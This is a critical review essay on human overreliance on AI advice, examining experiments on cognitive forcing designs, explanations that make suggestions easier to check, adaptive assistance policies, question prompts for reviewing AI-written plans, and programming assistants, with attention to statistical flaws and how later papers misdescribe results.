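In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason asked people to rate their trust in a simulated AI after each of 30 problems and observed what they did on the next one. Two groups of 30 laypeople answered science questions, and 20 doctors made diagnoses. Everyone gave an initial answer, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and gave a final answer, so the design could not explain differences in trust within a group. The correlation between trust level and overreliance ranged from .50 to .78. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's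 misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Those correlations are high partly because the researchers pooled decisions by trust level, which removes much of the noise in individual answers. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, reports a correlation of .425 between people's trust in the AI and how often they followed its advice. People who trusted it more also looked less at the evidence.

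Causation can also run the other way. Participants in the 2021 experiment rated their trust at the end of each block, so noticing the AI's mistakes could have led them to lower their ratings, which would produce the same negative correlation.

The published averages give an estimate of how much the difference between simple and forcing designs could have contributed. If a share *p* of the blocks used forcing, the contribution to the correlation between trust and accuracy on wrong-advice cases is

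*p*(1 − *p*) × (difference in average trust) × (difference in average accuracy) ÷ (*s*₁ × *s*₂),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of trust and accuracy. About 60% of the blocks with AI advice used forcing. Average trust was 0.19 lower with forcing, and accuracy in finding the right ingredient was 0.19 higher. The published standard errors imply standard deviations of about 0.9 and 0.3. The result is about −.03, while a correlation would have to reach about .13 in either direction to be significant with that many blocks. Differences between individual designs could add a little, but most of the correlation must come from differences between people who used the same design.

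The difficulty ratings lead to the same conclusion without any calculation. Simple and forcing designs had nearly the same average difficulty (2.86 and 2.84), so the difference between them cannot explain why higher difficulty went with catching more errors. If the researchers included the blocks without AI, those blocks may be part of the explanation, since people without the AI found the task hardest and did best on the wrong-advice meals. Including them would also strengthen the negative correlation between preference and performance. But that would be evidence about working without AI, not about forcing.

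Trust in the AI doesn't fully explain the pattern either, because people who trusted it more weren't significantly more likely to follow its correct suggestions. People who liked the system more, or who rated the task as difficult or the system as complex, were also worse at finding the right ingredient even when the AI had pointed it out. Some participants may have tended to agree with every statement and paid little attention to the meals, which would link high ratings to poor performance whichever design they had used.

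### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The 2021 experiment randomly assigned people to designs and compared the average ratings, which is the most direct test of whether cognitive forcing lowers ratings. The results for trust and preference were inconclusive. A larger version would settle the question, especially if participants chose between designs after using both.

The existing correlations would be more informative if researchers calculated them separately for each design. If a correlation were just as strong among people who all used the wait interface, waiting would not explain it. To find out whether stricter designs are less popular, researchers would need to compare average ratings with average overreliance across many designs of varying strictness. Asking about trust before the first case would also help, because ratings taken only at the end mix people's initial attitude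 to AI with what they learned during the session.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) compares trust across designs. Questions from the AI encouraged people to engage but reduced their trust, which suggests that a demanding interface can affect ratings directly. Showing the AI's confidence improved performance without significantly raising trust.

### Need for Cognition

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. Participants answered four questions from the Need for Cognition scale, which measures how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and the researchers split them into two groups at the median score.

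| | High: simple | High: forcing | Low: simple | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all cases | 66% | 68% | 45% | 44% |
| Right ingredient removed, wrong-advice cases | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Both choices right, wrong-advice cases | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Overreliance in choosing what to remove | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
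| Preference (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

The clearest evidence of an inversion is in the high group. With forcing, these people caught many more of the AI's errors, yet they trusted the AI significantly less, were less willing to use the system and found it more complex. None of the ratings differed significantly in the low group. The high group's dislike of forcing seems odd, since these people enjoy thinking. Perhaps they felt they would have thought carefully anyway and resented the interruption, but their 77% overreliance with simple explanations does not support that belief. Even in this group, the inversion applies only to cases where the AI's advice was wrong, because overall accuracy hardly changed.

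The researchers concluded that forcing mainly benefits people high in Need for Cognition, who already performed better, and might therefore widen the existing gap. The evidence for this is weak. When the advice was wrong, forcing improved the choice of what to remove by 21 points in the high group and 17 points in the low group, and both gains were significant. The groups diverge mainly when both choices have to be right, where only the high group's gain was significant. But a significant gain in one group and not the other does not establish that the gains differ. A rough calculation from the published means and test statistics suggests that the difference in benefit was not significant on either measure. The difference in how forcing affected preference was borderline.

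The scale may also have separated attentive workers from inattentive ones. The low group was less accurate overall and found the task and the system harder. It followed wrong suggestions less often only because it made more mistakes of its own (38% against 16% with simple explanations). It caught no more errors. The low group also rated every design about the same, as people clicking through a survey would.

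Later results on Need for Cognition are inconsistent. *Thinking Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports that people with lower Need for Cognition tended to follow the AI more, as did people with higher trust in AI. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between people high and low in Need for Cognition who assessed loan applications. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations, particularly among people low in Need for Cognition. That failure matters more than the difference between groups, because it casts doubt on how far the main effect of forcing extends beyond decisions about meals.

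### How later papers describe the experiment

The abstract of *To Trust or to Think* says that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Many later papers repeat or paraphrase this sentence. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) says that the most effective forcing functions received the lowest ratings. But the three forcing functions did not differ significantly in effectiveness or ratings, so the data do not show which was most effective. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) says that the benefits of forcing often come with lower usability and satisfaction. The complexity ratings in the 2021 experiment support the claim about usability, but the experiment did not measure satisfaction directly. The closest item, willingness to use the system frequently, showed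 no significant difference.

Other descriptions add details that were not in the experiment. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that the 2021 study required users to consider why the AI's suggestion might be wrong, and that people often found the most effective interventions "frustrating, complex, or cumbersome". None of the three forcing designs asked for reasons against the suggestion, and the questionnaire asked about complexity but not frustration. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* mentions a checklist among the forcing functions and reports that participants disliked the interventions. The 2021 paper mentions checklists only as an example from medicine. The mistake about the designs matters in practice because asking people to argue against a suggestion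 is much more demanding than making them wait 30 seconds, and might well have received different ratings.

Later papers also overstate the benefits of forcing. Ashktorab and colleagues write that forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations or the baseline did. But the baseline group had no AI to rely on, and it did much better than the forcing group on the meals for which the AI gave other groups wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists the influence of cognitive forcing on appropriate reliance as "Positive", but the 2021 averages suggest that people with forcing may have done slightly worse when the AI was right.

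## Designs that make checking cheaper or force thought only sometimes

Designers can make suggestions easier to check, or interrupt people only when a mistake is likely. Both approaches take less effort from users than forcing them to think about every case, so they might reduce overreliance without lowering ratings. Both have improved decisions in experiments, but few of those experiments report what participants thought of the designs.

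### Making a suggestion easy to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people accept wrong suggestions partly because checking isn't worth the effort. Reading a written argument about an LSAT question takes about as much work as answering it, and adding up a list of ingredients takes about as much as judging the plate of food. An explanation that saves no effort gives people no new reason to check. On this view, explanations should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to verify.

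The paper gives no formula, but a simple one captures the idea. If the AI is wrong on a share *w* of cases, a right answer is worth *b*, and checking turns a wrong suggestion into a right answer with probability *g*, then checking pays when

*w* × *g* × *b* > cost of checking.

Suppose a correct decision earns 50 cents and checking always catches and corrects the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking raises expected earnings by 10 cents per decision, which may justify the effort. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the gain is 1 cent. People may therefore check less as AI systems improve, even if explanations get no worse.

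Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) and hard (50 by 50) mazes, each with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. One group of participants saw only the suggested exit. A second also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so participants could check it by looking for that crossing instead of solving the maze. A third group got the same path in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves.

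The published estimates appear to be log-odds, and the table shows them as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and one above 1 means more overreliance in the condition named first.

| Comparison | Mazes | People | Odds ratio for accepting a wrong suggestion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation against highlighted path | Easy | 170 | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| No explanation against highlighted path | Medium | 170 | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
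| No explanation against highlighted path | Hard | 170 | 5.7 (2.4 to 16) |
| Written path against highlighted path | Medium | 170 | 5.1 (1.7 to 16) |
| Written path against highlighted path | Hard | 170 | 5.1 (2.0 to 13) |
| 1-cent against 50-cent reward | Hard | 114 | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) |

On hard mazes, the highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance. An odds ratio of 5.7 means that someone who would otherwise accept 60% of wrong suggestions would accept about 21%. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy also rose. Lower overreliance doesn't guarantee this, because a person who spots a crossing still has to find the right exit among the other three. The benefit appeared again with new participants in the experiment with cash rewards. Paying more for right answers also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts.

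The written path did no better than no explanation, although it contained the same information as the highlighted path. The comparison between the two paths is not fully randomised, because the researchers recruited the written-path group later and compared it with people from the first study. Still, the difference is large and appears at both levels of difficulty.

The evidence that explanations make no difference on easy mazes is much weaker. The interval includes large effects in both directions. The researchers also analysed the hard mazes in a separate model, so they did not directly test whether the benefit grows with difficulty.

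To see how far overreliance could fall, the researchers also tested a path that turned blue after going through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion, though each person received only three. In practice, software that can detect an illegal move could withhold the suggestion or look for another path instead of showing the error to the user. The plain highlighted path is the more useful model because it lets people find errors that the software has not marked.

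Most AI advice is harder to check than a route through a maze. An explanation of a diagnosis may mention a few relevant symptoms without showing that the diagnosis follows from them, whereas a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. The maze explanations also always described the AI's route accurately, while real systems can produce explanations that hide the source of a mistake.

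Before their maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two studies of a more realistic task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and the interface highlighted the text that contained the AI's answer. They saw no large effect, stopped well short of the planned number of participants and did not report the values. They suspect that even their five-paragraph passages were easy to skim, and many participants did describe skimming or searching the text. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after their prediction had failed. They preregistered most of the maze studies separately, so those results are still good evidence about mazes, but it is uncertain whether they apply to documents.

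Written explanations also did little to help people spot errors in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment on AI advice based on several types of input. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. The combined score for appropriate reliance improved by 2 to 4 percentage points, but only because people agreed more when the AI was right. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

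### Partial explanations

If full explanations make people careless, showing only part of one might get them to work out the rest. Sander de Jong and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network in which each link has a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. In both studies, people saw suggested solutions with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

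Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In these tasks, any benefit from having people fill in the missing part was smaller than the loss from leaving it out.

The result doesn't even establish that partial explanations made people think harder. If explanations help in proportion to how much they contain, people given a partial one will do better than those given none and worse than those given a full one, even if they don't think any harder. If people had done better with partial explanations than with full ones, that would have been good evidence of extra thought. Without that, researchers would need a separate measure of effort, such as whether people reconstructed the missing steps.

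The result is compatible with the benefits of forcing in the 2021 experiment because the two studies withheld different things. Buçinca and colleagues delayed the suggestion or made people ask for it, which gave them a chance to form their own answer, but showed the complete explanation once the suggestion appeared. De Jong's team showed the suggestion but permanently held back some of the evidence for checking it, which made the AI's answer harder to test. *AI Watchdog* obscures this difference by calling the conditions partial and complete solutions.

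Task difficulty also mattered. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), de Jong writes that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason on their own and otherwise relied on the AI. With the mazes, explanations clearly helped only on the hardest task. These results seem to conflict, but a highlighted path replaces the hard part of the work, while a partial explanation leaves some of it to the user. People who can't do that part have little choice but to accept the suggestion or guess.

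The abstract reports that people high in Need for Cognition benefited more from the explanations, but it gives no ratings of trust or satisfaction. It is therefore unknown whether participants would have preferred the full explanations, which helped them most.

### Choosing when to intervene

A forcing step on every case has a cost when the AI is right. If the 2021 figures hold elsewhere (19 points gained on wrong advice, roughly 5 lost on correct advice), forcing on cases with an error rate of *p* changes accuracy by

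19*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 24*p* − 5 percentage points.

Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of cases, and its confidence score marks a fifth of all cases as doubtful. It is wrong on 40% of the doubtful cases and 2.5% of the rest. Forcing people to think through every case would lower overall accuracy by 2.6 points, while forcing them to do so only on the doubtful cases would raise it by 0.9 points and interrupt them a fifth as often. The gain is small, but selective forcing avoids reducing accuracy on the cases where the AI is reliable.

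In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used data from earlier users to decide what help to give. Reinforcement learning finds a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, by estimating which actions lead to the most reward. "Offline" means the software learns from existing records rather than by experimenting on people while they use it.

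The procedure had five steps.

1. The researchers defined the state, meaning the information available before each decision. It included how uncertain the AI was and the person's Need for Cognition.
2. They defined four types of assistance as the possible actions. One gave an explanation without a recommendation, and another gave help only on request.
3. They chose a reward. One version rewarded correct answers during the task, another rewarded correct answers on later questions that tested what people had learned, and a third combined the two.
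4. They collected data from 142 people who made a series of decisions about prescribing exercise. The software chose each type of assistance at random and equally often, so the data showed how each one worked in different states.
5. They applied Q-learning, which estimates the value of giving assistance *a* in state *s*, including its effect on later decisions.

In its standard form, Q-learning looks for values that satisfy

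*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The maximum is taken over the types of assistance *a*′ available in that next state. Once the values are known, the software reads the current state and gives the assistance with the highest value.

For example, suppose only the accuracy of the current answer matters. When the AI is confident, the data might show that people are right 85% of the time with a recommendation and 75% with an explanation alone, so the software gives the recommendation. When the AI is unsure, the figures might be 50% and 60%, so the software gives only the explanation. If learning matters too, an explanation alone could be the better choice even when it lowers accuracy now.

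In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, the policies trained for accuracy led to significantly better decisions than the other kinds of support. People using them also achieved complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Learning was harder to improve. The policy trained for it beat the accuracy policy only among people low in Need for Cognition, and only in the first experiment.

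The learned policies also showed that people low in Need for Cognition seldom asked for help when it was available on demand. For them, an on-demand interface is close to having no AI, so it prevents overreliance but also removes the benefit of good advice. An average across all users would hide this difference.

A policy of this kind cannot observe whether the AI is right on the current case. It depends on signals such as the AI's uncertainty, so it will give a recommendation without friction when the AI is confident and wrong. The headline results are for accuracy and learning, and they don't report cases with wrong advice separately. The improvement in accuracy is therefore good evidence for adapting assistance, but not direct evidence that overreliance fell. The headline results also don't include satisfaction or trust ratings. Buçinca and colleagues mention that a reward could include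 enjoyment, but they trained these policies only for accuracy and learning.

De Jong raises further problems with adapting assistance to the user. A novice may benefit when the system holds back an answer, while an expert who can evaluate the answer may find the delay tedious. To treat them differently, the system has to judge their competence, which gives professionals somewhat less control over how they work and learn. People may also get used to repeated prompts and respond without thinking, as they do with frequent security warnings. Interrupting people less often might slow this, but single-session experiments can't show whether it does. Even if the prompts keep working, organisations that measure speed may choose a rival tool without them.

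### Questions and contrastive explanations

An interface can also prompt thought by asking a question. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people judged claims better when shown the AI's assessments as questions than when given causal explanations or no feedback. A question can point to a possible flaw without stating a conclusion for the user to accept. But the user must be able to recognise the flaw, which is also a limit of partial explanations.

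Contrastive explanations give people more information instead of asking them to supply it. They explain why the AI chose its answer over another answer, called the foil, while one-sided explanations give reasons only for the AI's choice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used a predicted human answer as the foil, so that the explanation addressed the mistake a person was likely to make. Among 628 participants, these explanations improved people's later decisions without AI more than one-sided explanations did, and did not reduce accuracy while people had the AI's help.

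This is evidence about skill rather than overreliance. A person who learns the task should get better at noticing wrong advice, but the reported comparison doesn't test that directly. The method also needs a good prediction of what the person would have answered. If the prediction is wrong, the explanation may address a mistake the person would not have made.

Counterfactual explanations, a related type, describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, such as a higher income on a loan application. Cau found that people rated these explanations lower for understanding than other types but made more accurate decisions with them. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also increased reliance and reduced cognitive load. A designer who chose the explanation that users found clearest would have missed these benefits.

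### Whether people prefer the designs that help them

The maze experiments come closest to showing that one design can improve both performance and preference. In the last of them, 76 people chose between solving a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and solving it for fewer credits with an explanation as well. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed after each choice. After five choices, the researchers took 100 minus the final offer as the value of the explanation. Because this measures preference by what people give up, a habit of agreeing with every statement can't inflate it.

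Half of the participants compared highlighted and written paths on medium mazes, and they gave up about 19 more credits for the highlighted path than for the written one (95% interval 10 to 28). The highlighted path also led to less overreliance on mazes of the same size, so preference and performance favoured the same design. The other half gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones.

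These values reflect expected earnings as well as how much people liked the explanations. Participants earned credits for correct answers, so an explanation that improved their chances was worth paying for even if they disliked it. Someone who expected to be right 60% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it would earn the same on average from 100 credits without it as from 75 with it. The sums were also tiny, since 19 credits on a medium maze were worth about 2 cents. The exact values are uncertain because the published rule for changing the offer would sometimes raise it after a person had chosen the explanation. This contradicts the description in the text and may be a misprint.

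Performance and preference were also measured in different people, and the participants who made these choices never saw hard mazes, where the highlighted path most clearly helped compared with no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues also asked about trust, difficulty and preference in questionnaires, but their paper does not compare the answers across designs. The result shows that a design can reduce overreliance and still be the one people value more. It does not show that people would prefer a highlighted path to a forcing step, because no one chose between the two.

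For the other designs, the evidence on preference is thinner or less favourable. In *Engaging with AI*, questions from the AI lowered trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from agents programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions. In a cooking scenario, the contrastive explanation left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped, because this did not distinguish the agent's choice from the alternative. Contrastive explanations led to higher trust than full ones, but people did not consistently prefer them. The paper calls this a difference between preference and effectiveness, but it measured effectiveness as trust in a trustworthy system. Higher trust was appropriate there, but would have been a drawback if the agent had been wrong.

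## Reviewing AI plans for writing tasks

An AI-written report can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out what its reader needs, whereas a suggested route through a maze is either right or wrong. Welzel and Vincent (2026) note that much of the research on overreliance has used binary decisions and overlooked open-ended tasks. Ghosh and colleagues studied writing tasks in which the AI shows its planned steps as well as the finished draft. They tested whether questions about the plan help people notice that the AI has taken the wrong approach.

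An AI's plan is quicker to check than its draft because it is shorter, but people can still accept a bad plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI agents that handle everyday tasks, some participants who were supposed to correct a plan missed its flaws. The researchers suspect that wrong steps are easy to overlook when they are convincing. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), refining the AI's plans raised people's trust but did not significantly improve how accurately they judged the plans.

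### What participants saw

Ghosh and colleagues recruited 214 people in the UK and the US for an online session of about an hour. Everyone reviewed the same five plans and drafts in the same order. The researchers had produced them in advance with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For three of the tasks, they told the model to put an error in the plan, and the draft followed the faulty plan.

| Task | Planted error |
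|---|---|
| Notice about three improvements at a library | None (warm-up) |
| Report on user reviews of a productivity app | A step that emphasises the positive reviews |
| Persuasive essay for allowing imports of prescription drugs | None |
| Summary of council minutes for a mayor | No step for follow-up actions, which the task asked for |
| Summary of new findings about Anne Frank's death | Unneeded steps about broader themes and her diary's importance |

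In the app task, participants had a long list of reviews, many of them complaints about unreliable syncing and disappearing reminders.

1. The participant clicked a button to get help from the AI. A six-step plan appeared, followed by a draft of about 500 words that described a "largely positive user experience".
2. The participant rated how well they understood the plan and how close the plan and draft were to being ready to use.
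3. The participant answered the forcing questions for their group. The control group only clicked "Proceed".
4. The participant rated readiness again and wrote feedback for improving the plan or draft. Good feedback could earn a bonus.
5. The participant filled in a version of the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Those who had answered forcing questions also rated how demanding and how helpful the questions were.

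For the assumptions question, participants had to say what the AI had taken for granted in at least one step of its plan. They could tick suggested answers or write their own. For the faulty step in the app task, one suggested answer was "Highlighting positives maintains team confidence and that is most important".

The what-if question asked participants to pick the most critical step and describe in a few words what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.

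The control group rated the draft's readiness twice and wrote feedback that could earn them money, which is more checking than most people do before using an AI draft. The experiment therefore measures what a question about the plan adds to an already careful review, not how much it would help someone who would otherwise copy the draft straight into an email.

### Overreliance with each question

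The researchers used each participant's written feedback to score reliance, counting a missed planted error as overreliance and the rejection of an error-free plan or draft as underreliance.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, a significant difference (p = .008). No other difference in overreliance was significant, so there is no clear evidence that any forcing condition reduced overreliance compared with the control. The abstract's statement that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong.

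The test statistic implies a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points between the two questions, or about half an error per person over the three faulty tasks. This difference would be useful if it is real, but the test treated 285 judgements from 95 people as independent. If each person's judgements correlated with one another at .3, the p-value would rise to about .07.

A benefit over the control is also possible. Even if every judgement is treated as independent, the comparison between the assumptions group and the control had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 16 points or larger.

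Underreliance was also lowest with the assumptions question, though the difference was not significant. This is some evidence that the question did not simply make people suspicious of everything. However, the measure assumes that the supposedly error-free drafts have no real faults. The essay on drug imports, meant for a meeting with a health ministry, refers to "the drug_importation_facts.md file". A careful reviewer would object to that, and it is unclear how the researchers would have scored the objection.

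The groups may also have differed in makeup by the end. The researchers assigned people to conditions in rotation, so the four groups must have started at nearly the same size. But 60 people finished in the control group, 59 in the combined group, 50 in the what-if question group and 45 in the assumptions question group, which the researchers attribute to dropout. About a quarter of the assumptions group must have left, and if less diligent people were more likely to leave, the assumptions question would look better than it is.

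### Why the assumptions question may have worked better

Ghosh and colleagues argue that looking for assumptions suits reviewing a plan because each step contains some. Imagining a failure and following its consequences through the later steps takes more work. Participants rated the assumptions question as the least demanding, but its rating differed significantly only from that of the combined version. Overall workload did not differ significantly among the four groups.

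Judging by the materials, a simpler explanation is that the assumptions question gave people hints. GPT-4o wrote the question's suggested answers separately for each step, and some nearly state the error. In the council task, which asked for action items, one suggested answer for the last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness". Anyone who read it had good reason to look for the missing actions. The what-if question used the same template for every task and contained no such hints.

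The what-if question could also draw attention away from the errors. In the council task, the error was a missing step, so nobody could select it as the most critical one. In the Anne Frank task, the errors were unnecessary steps, which a sensible reader would be unlikely to select. Only the app task had a faulty step that someone could plausibly have called critical.

There is also no good evidence that the two questions produced the kinds of thinking the researchers intended. When participants described how the questions had influenced them, those given the assumptions question most often showed signs of testing hypotheses, and those given the what-if question most often showed signs of analysing arguments. This is the opposite of what the researchers intended, although the difference was not significant. A fairer test would give both questions equally specific hints, or give neither any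 hints.

### Contradictory results for accuracy

The paper also reports accuracy over all five tasks, counting feedback as accurate if it found the planted error or correctly found none. In the raw data, accuracy was significantly higher with the assumptions question than with the what-if question (p = .04). A statistical model that adjusted for the task and for personal traits such as Need for Cognition ranked the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw data.

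| Condition | Rank on raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions question | 1 | 33% |
| Both questions | 2 | 42% |
| Control | 3 | 52% |
| What-if question | 4 | 58% |

In the model, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions question were 0.45 times those in the control group (95% interval 0.27 to 0.75). Taken at face value, this estimate means the question made people much worse at judging the AI's work. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless call the adjusted order consistent with the raw one.

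The most likely explanation is that the model's outcome was coded backwards, so that the percentages are rates of inaccurate feedback. The task results also support this, since the raw data show lower accuracy on the three tasks with errors, but the model shows higher accuracy on them. Adjusting for personal traits can't explain that reversal, because every participant did all five tasks. The appendix also describes the 33% as a lower likelihood of mistakes, although it defines the outcome as a correct answer.

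If the coding is backwards, the evidence for the assumptions question is stronger than the paper claims. Participants who used it would have given inaccurate feedback 33% of the time, compared with 52% in the control group, and the model gives a p-value of .002 for that difference. But the appendix reports a p-value of .33 for the same comparison after correcting for multiple tests. Such a correction should have raised .002 to only about .01.

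Backwards coding would not explain the size of the effects either, because the adjusted gap between the assumptions and what-if questions is 25 points, about twice what the raw test implies. Only a reanalysis of the data could show which figures are right, so the odds ratio cannot be used as evidence for or against the question. The paper is a January 2026 preprint. Sarkar's list of his work, *Publications & related shenanigans*, updated in September 2026, does not include a journal or conference version, so peer reviewers may not have checked these figures.

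### Ratings of helpfulness

Participants rated the combined version significantly more helpful than the assumptions question (p = .0001) or the what-if question (p = .01). The ratings of the two single questions did not differ significantly. According to the abstract, participants perceived the what-if question as the most helpful, but this claim leaves out the combined version and relies on a non-significant difference.

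| Comparison | Overreliance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions against what-if | Significantly lower with assumptions | No significant difference |
| Assumptions against both | No significant difference | Significantly higher with both |
| What-if against both | No significant difference | Significantly higher with both |

The results fit a decoupling better than an inversion, which no pair in the table shows. People rated the version with the most questions highest, but it did not reduce overreliance the most. Their ratings also did not clearly distinguish the two questions that differed in overreliance.

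Even the differences in helpfulness are uncertain. According to the methods section, the researchers averaged each person's ratings over the five tasks, but the published statistics show that the tests counted every rating separately. The test statistic comparing the combined version with the assumptions question is 26,534, but it could not exceed 2,655 with one average per person. If each person's ratings correlated at .5, which is plausible for repeated ratings of similar questions, neither of the significant differences would remain significant after correction.

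Participants rated how helpful the questions were for giving feedback about the plan and draft, which is narrower than whether they liked the questions. Describing what would happen if a step failed could give people something to write in the feedback box, even if it was not the planted error. In that case, the questions did help with the task as participants understood it, and their ratings were not a mistake.

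The control group had no questions to rate, so these ratings can't show whether people would rather have no forcing step. Any mismatch is between different kinds of friction. It is not evidence that people dislike friction itself, although many later papers drew that conclusion from the 2021 forcing experiment. The final questionnaire asked whether participants had enjoyed the tasks, whether the questions had interfered with their understanding, and whether they would want similar questions in their own AI tools, but Ghosh and colleagues do not report the answers.

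### What people preferred after trying each version

The researchers also interviewed 12 other people, who reviewed the library, app and essay tasks while thinking aloud. Each person tried the assumptions question, the what-if question and no question, in varying order. They did not try the combined version.

| | Assumptions | What-if | No question | Both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked most | 6 | 4 | 1 | – |
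| Best for critical review | 7 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Least useful | 3 | 1 | 7 | – |
| Would keep for daily work | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The first and third rows account for only 11 of the 12 people. Ten people preferred one of the forcing questions. The most popular of these had the lowest overreliance in the online experiment, so preference and performance favoured the same design, unlike the helpfulness ratings. The interviews are better evidence of preference in one respect, because each person could compare the versions.

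Several people said the assumptions question helped them start a long review. One said it "guided me on what path to take", and another said it helped them understand the draft more deeply and make better suggestions. Those who favoured the what-if question said it made them test the AI's reasoning or see how much the plan depended on a single step. Others found it tiring, and one called it "more mental work than I expected". Most people who complained about the assumptions question felt the AI's reasoning was already clear.

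Twelve people are too few to establish which question most users would choose. The researcher interviewing them had also asked them to review the AI's work critically, so they may have felt awkward saying they preferred no help with it. After the first version, they were rereading an app report and an essay they had already reviewed, so a question could seem redundant because they had already found the problem. The paper does not report how many errors they caught with each version, so readers can't link an individual's preference to their performance.

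Two people said they would not keep using either question in their daily work, because the questions interfered with their own way of reviewing and they already considered themselves critical of AI output. One of them had skimmed the app draft and not known how to start checking it. The assumptions question led this person to return to a step in the plan and notice that the AI seemed to rely on information it did not have.

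## Programming assistants

Code is easier to grade than a written report because tests can show whether it works. Experiments with programming assistants often measure how long people take to produce working code, not how often they accept wrong suggestions. A programmer can see whether a program runs but not how long the task would have taken without the AI, so opinions about whether an assistant saves time are partly guesswork.

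### RealHumanEval

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the assistants that programmers prefer also make them faster. The 243 participants, 80% of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many Python tasks as they could. The 17 tasks included algorithm puzzles, data manipulation and changes to existing code. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests.

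A control group of 39 people had no AI. Each of the other participants used one model, either as autocomplete or as chat. Autocomplete showed a suggestion in grey whenever they stopped typing for two seconds, while chat answered questions in a side window. The experiment used CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 in both forms. The researchers later added a group that used GPT-4o in chat, which was not part of the random assignment. The models did not receive the task description unless the participant typed it in.

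The researchers measured preference by the share of autocomplete suggestions that people accepted, the share of chat replies from which they copied code, and a helpfulness rating from 1 to 10. They measured productivity by time per task and the number of tasks completed.

| Model | Time per task compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
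| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. Only the time saved with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant (p = .04), and no model significantly increased the number of tasks completed.

People seem to have saved time with CodeLlama-34b but not with the smaller CodeLlama-7b, yet they accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions, copied less of its code and rated it lower. This looks like an inversion of performance and preference. The difference in speed is fairly well supported. In chat, people finished tasks 22.8% faster with the larger model than with the smaller one (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). The difference in preference is less certain, because neither the gap in acceptance (p = .19) nor that in copying was significant.

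Three models are too few to establish Mozannar and colleagues' conclusion that preferences do not correlate with performance. Across the three, the correlation between time saved and helpfulness is about .15, and only a correlation above .99 would be significant. GPT-3.5 also came first on every measure in the table. GPT-4o got the highest helpfulness rating, 6.9, and saved about 60 seconds per task, though that saving was not significant.

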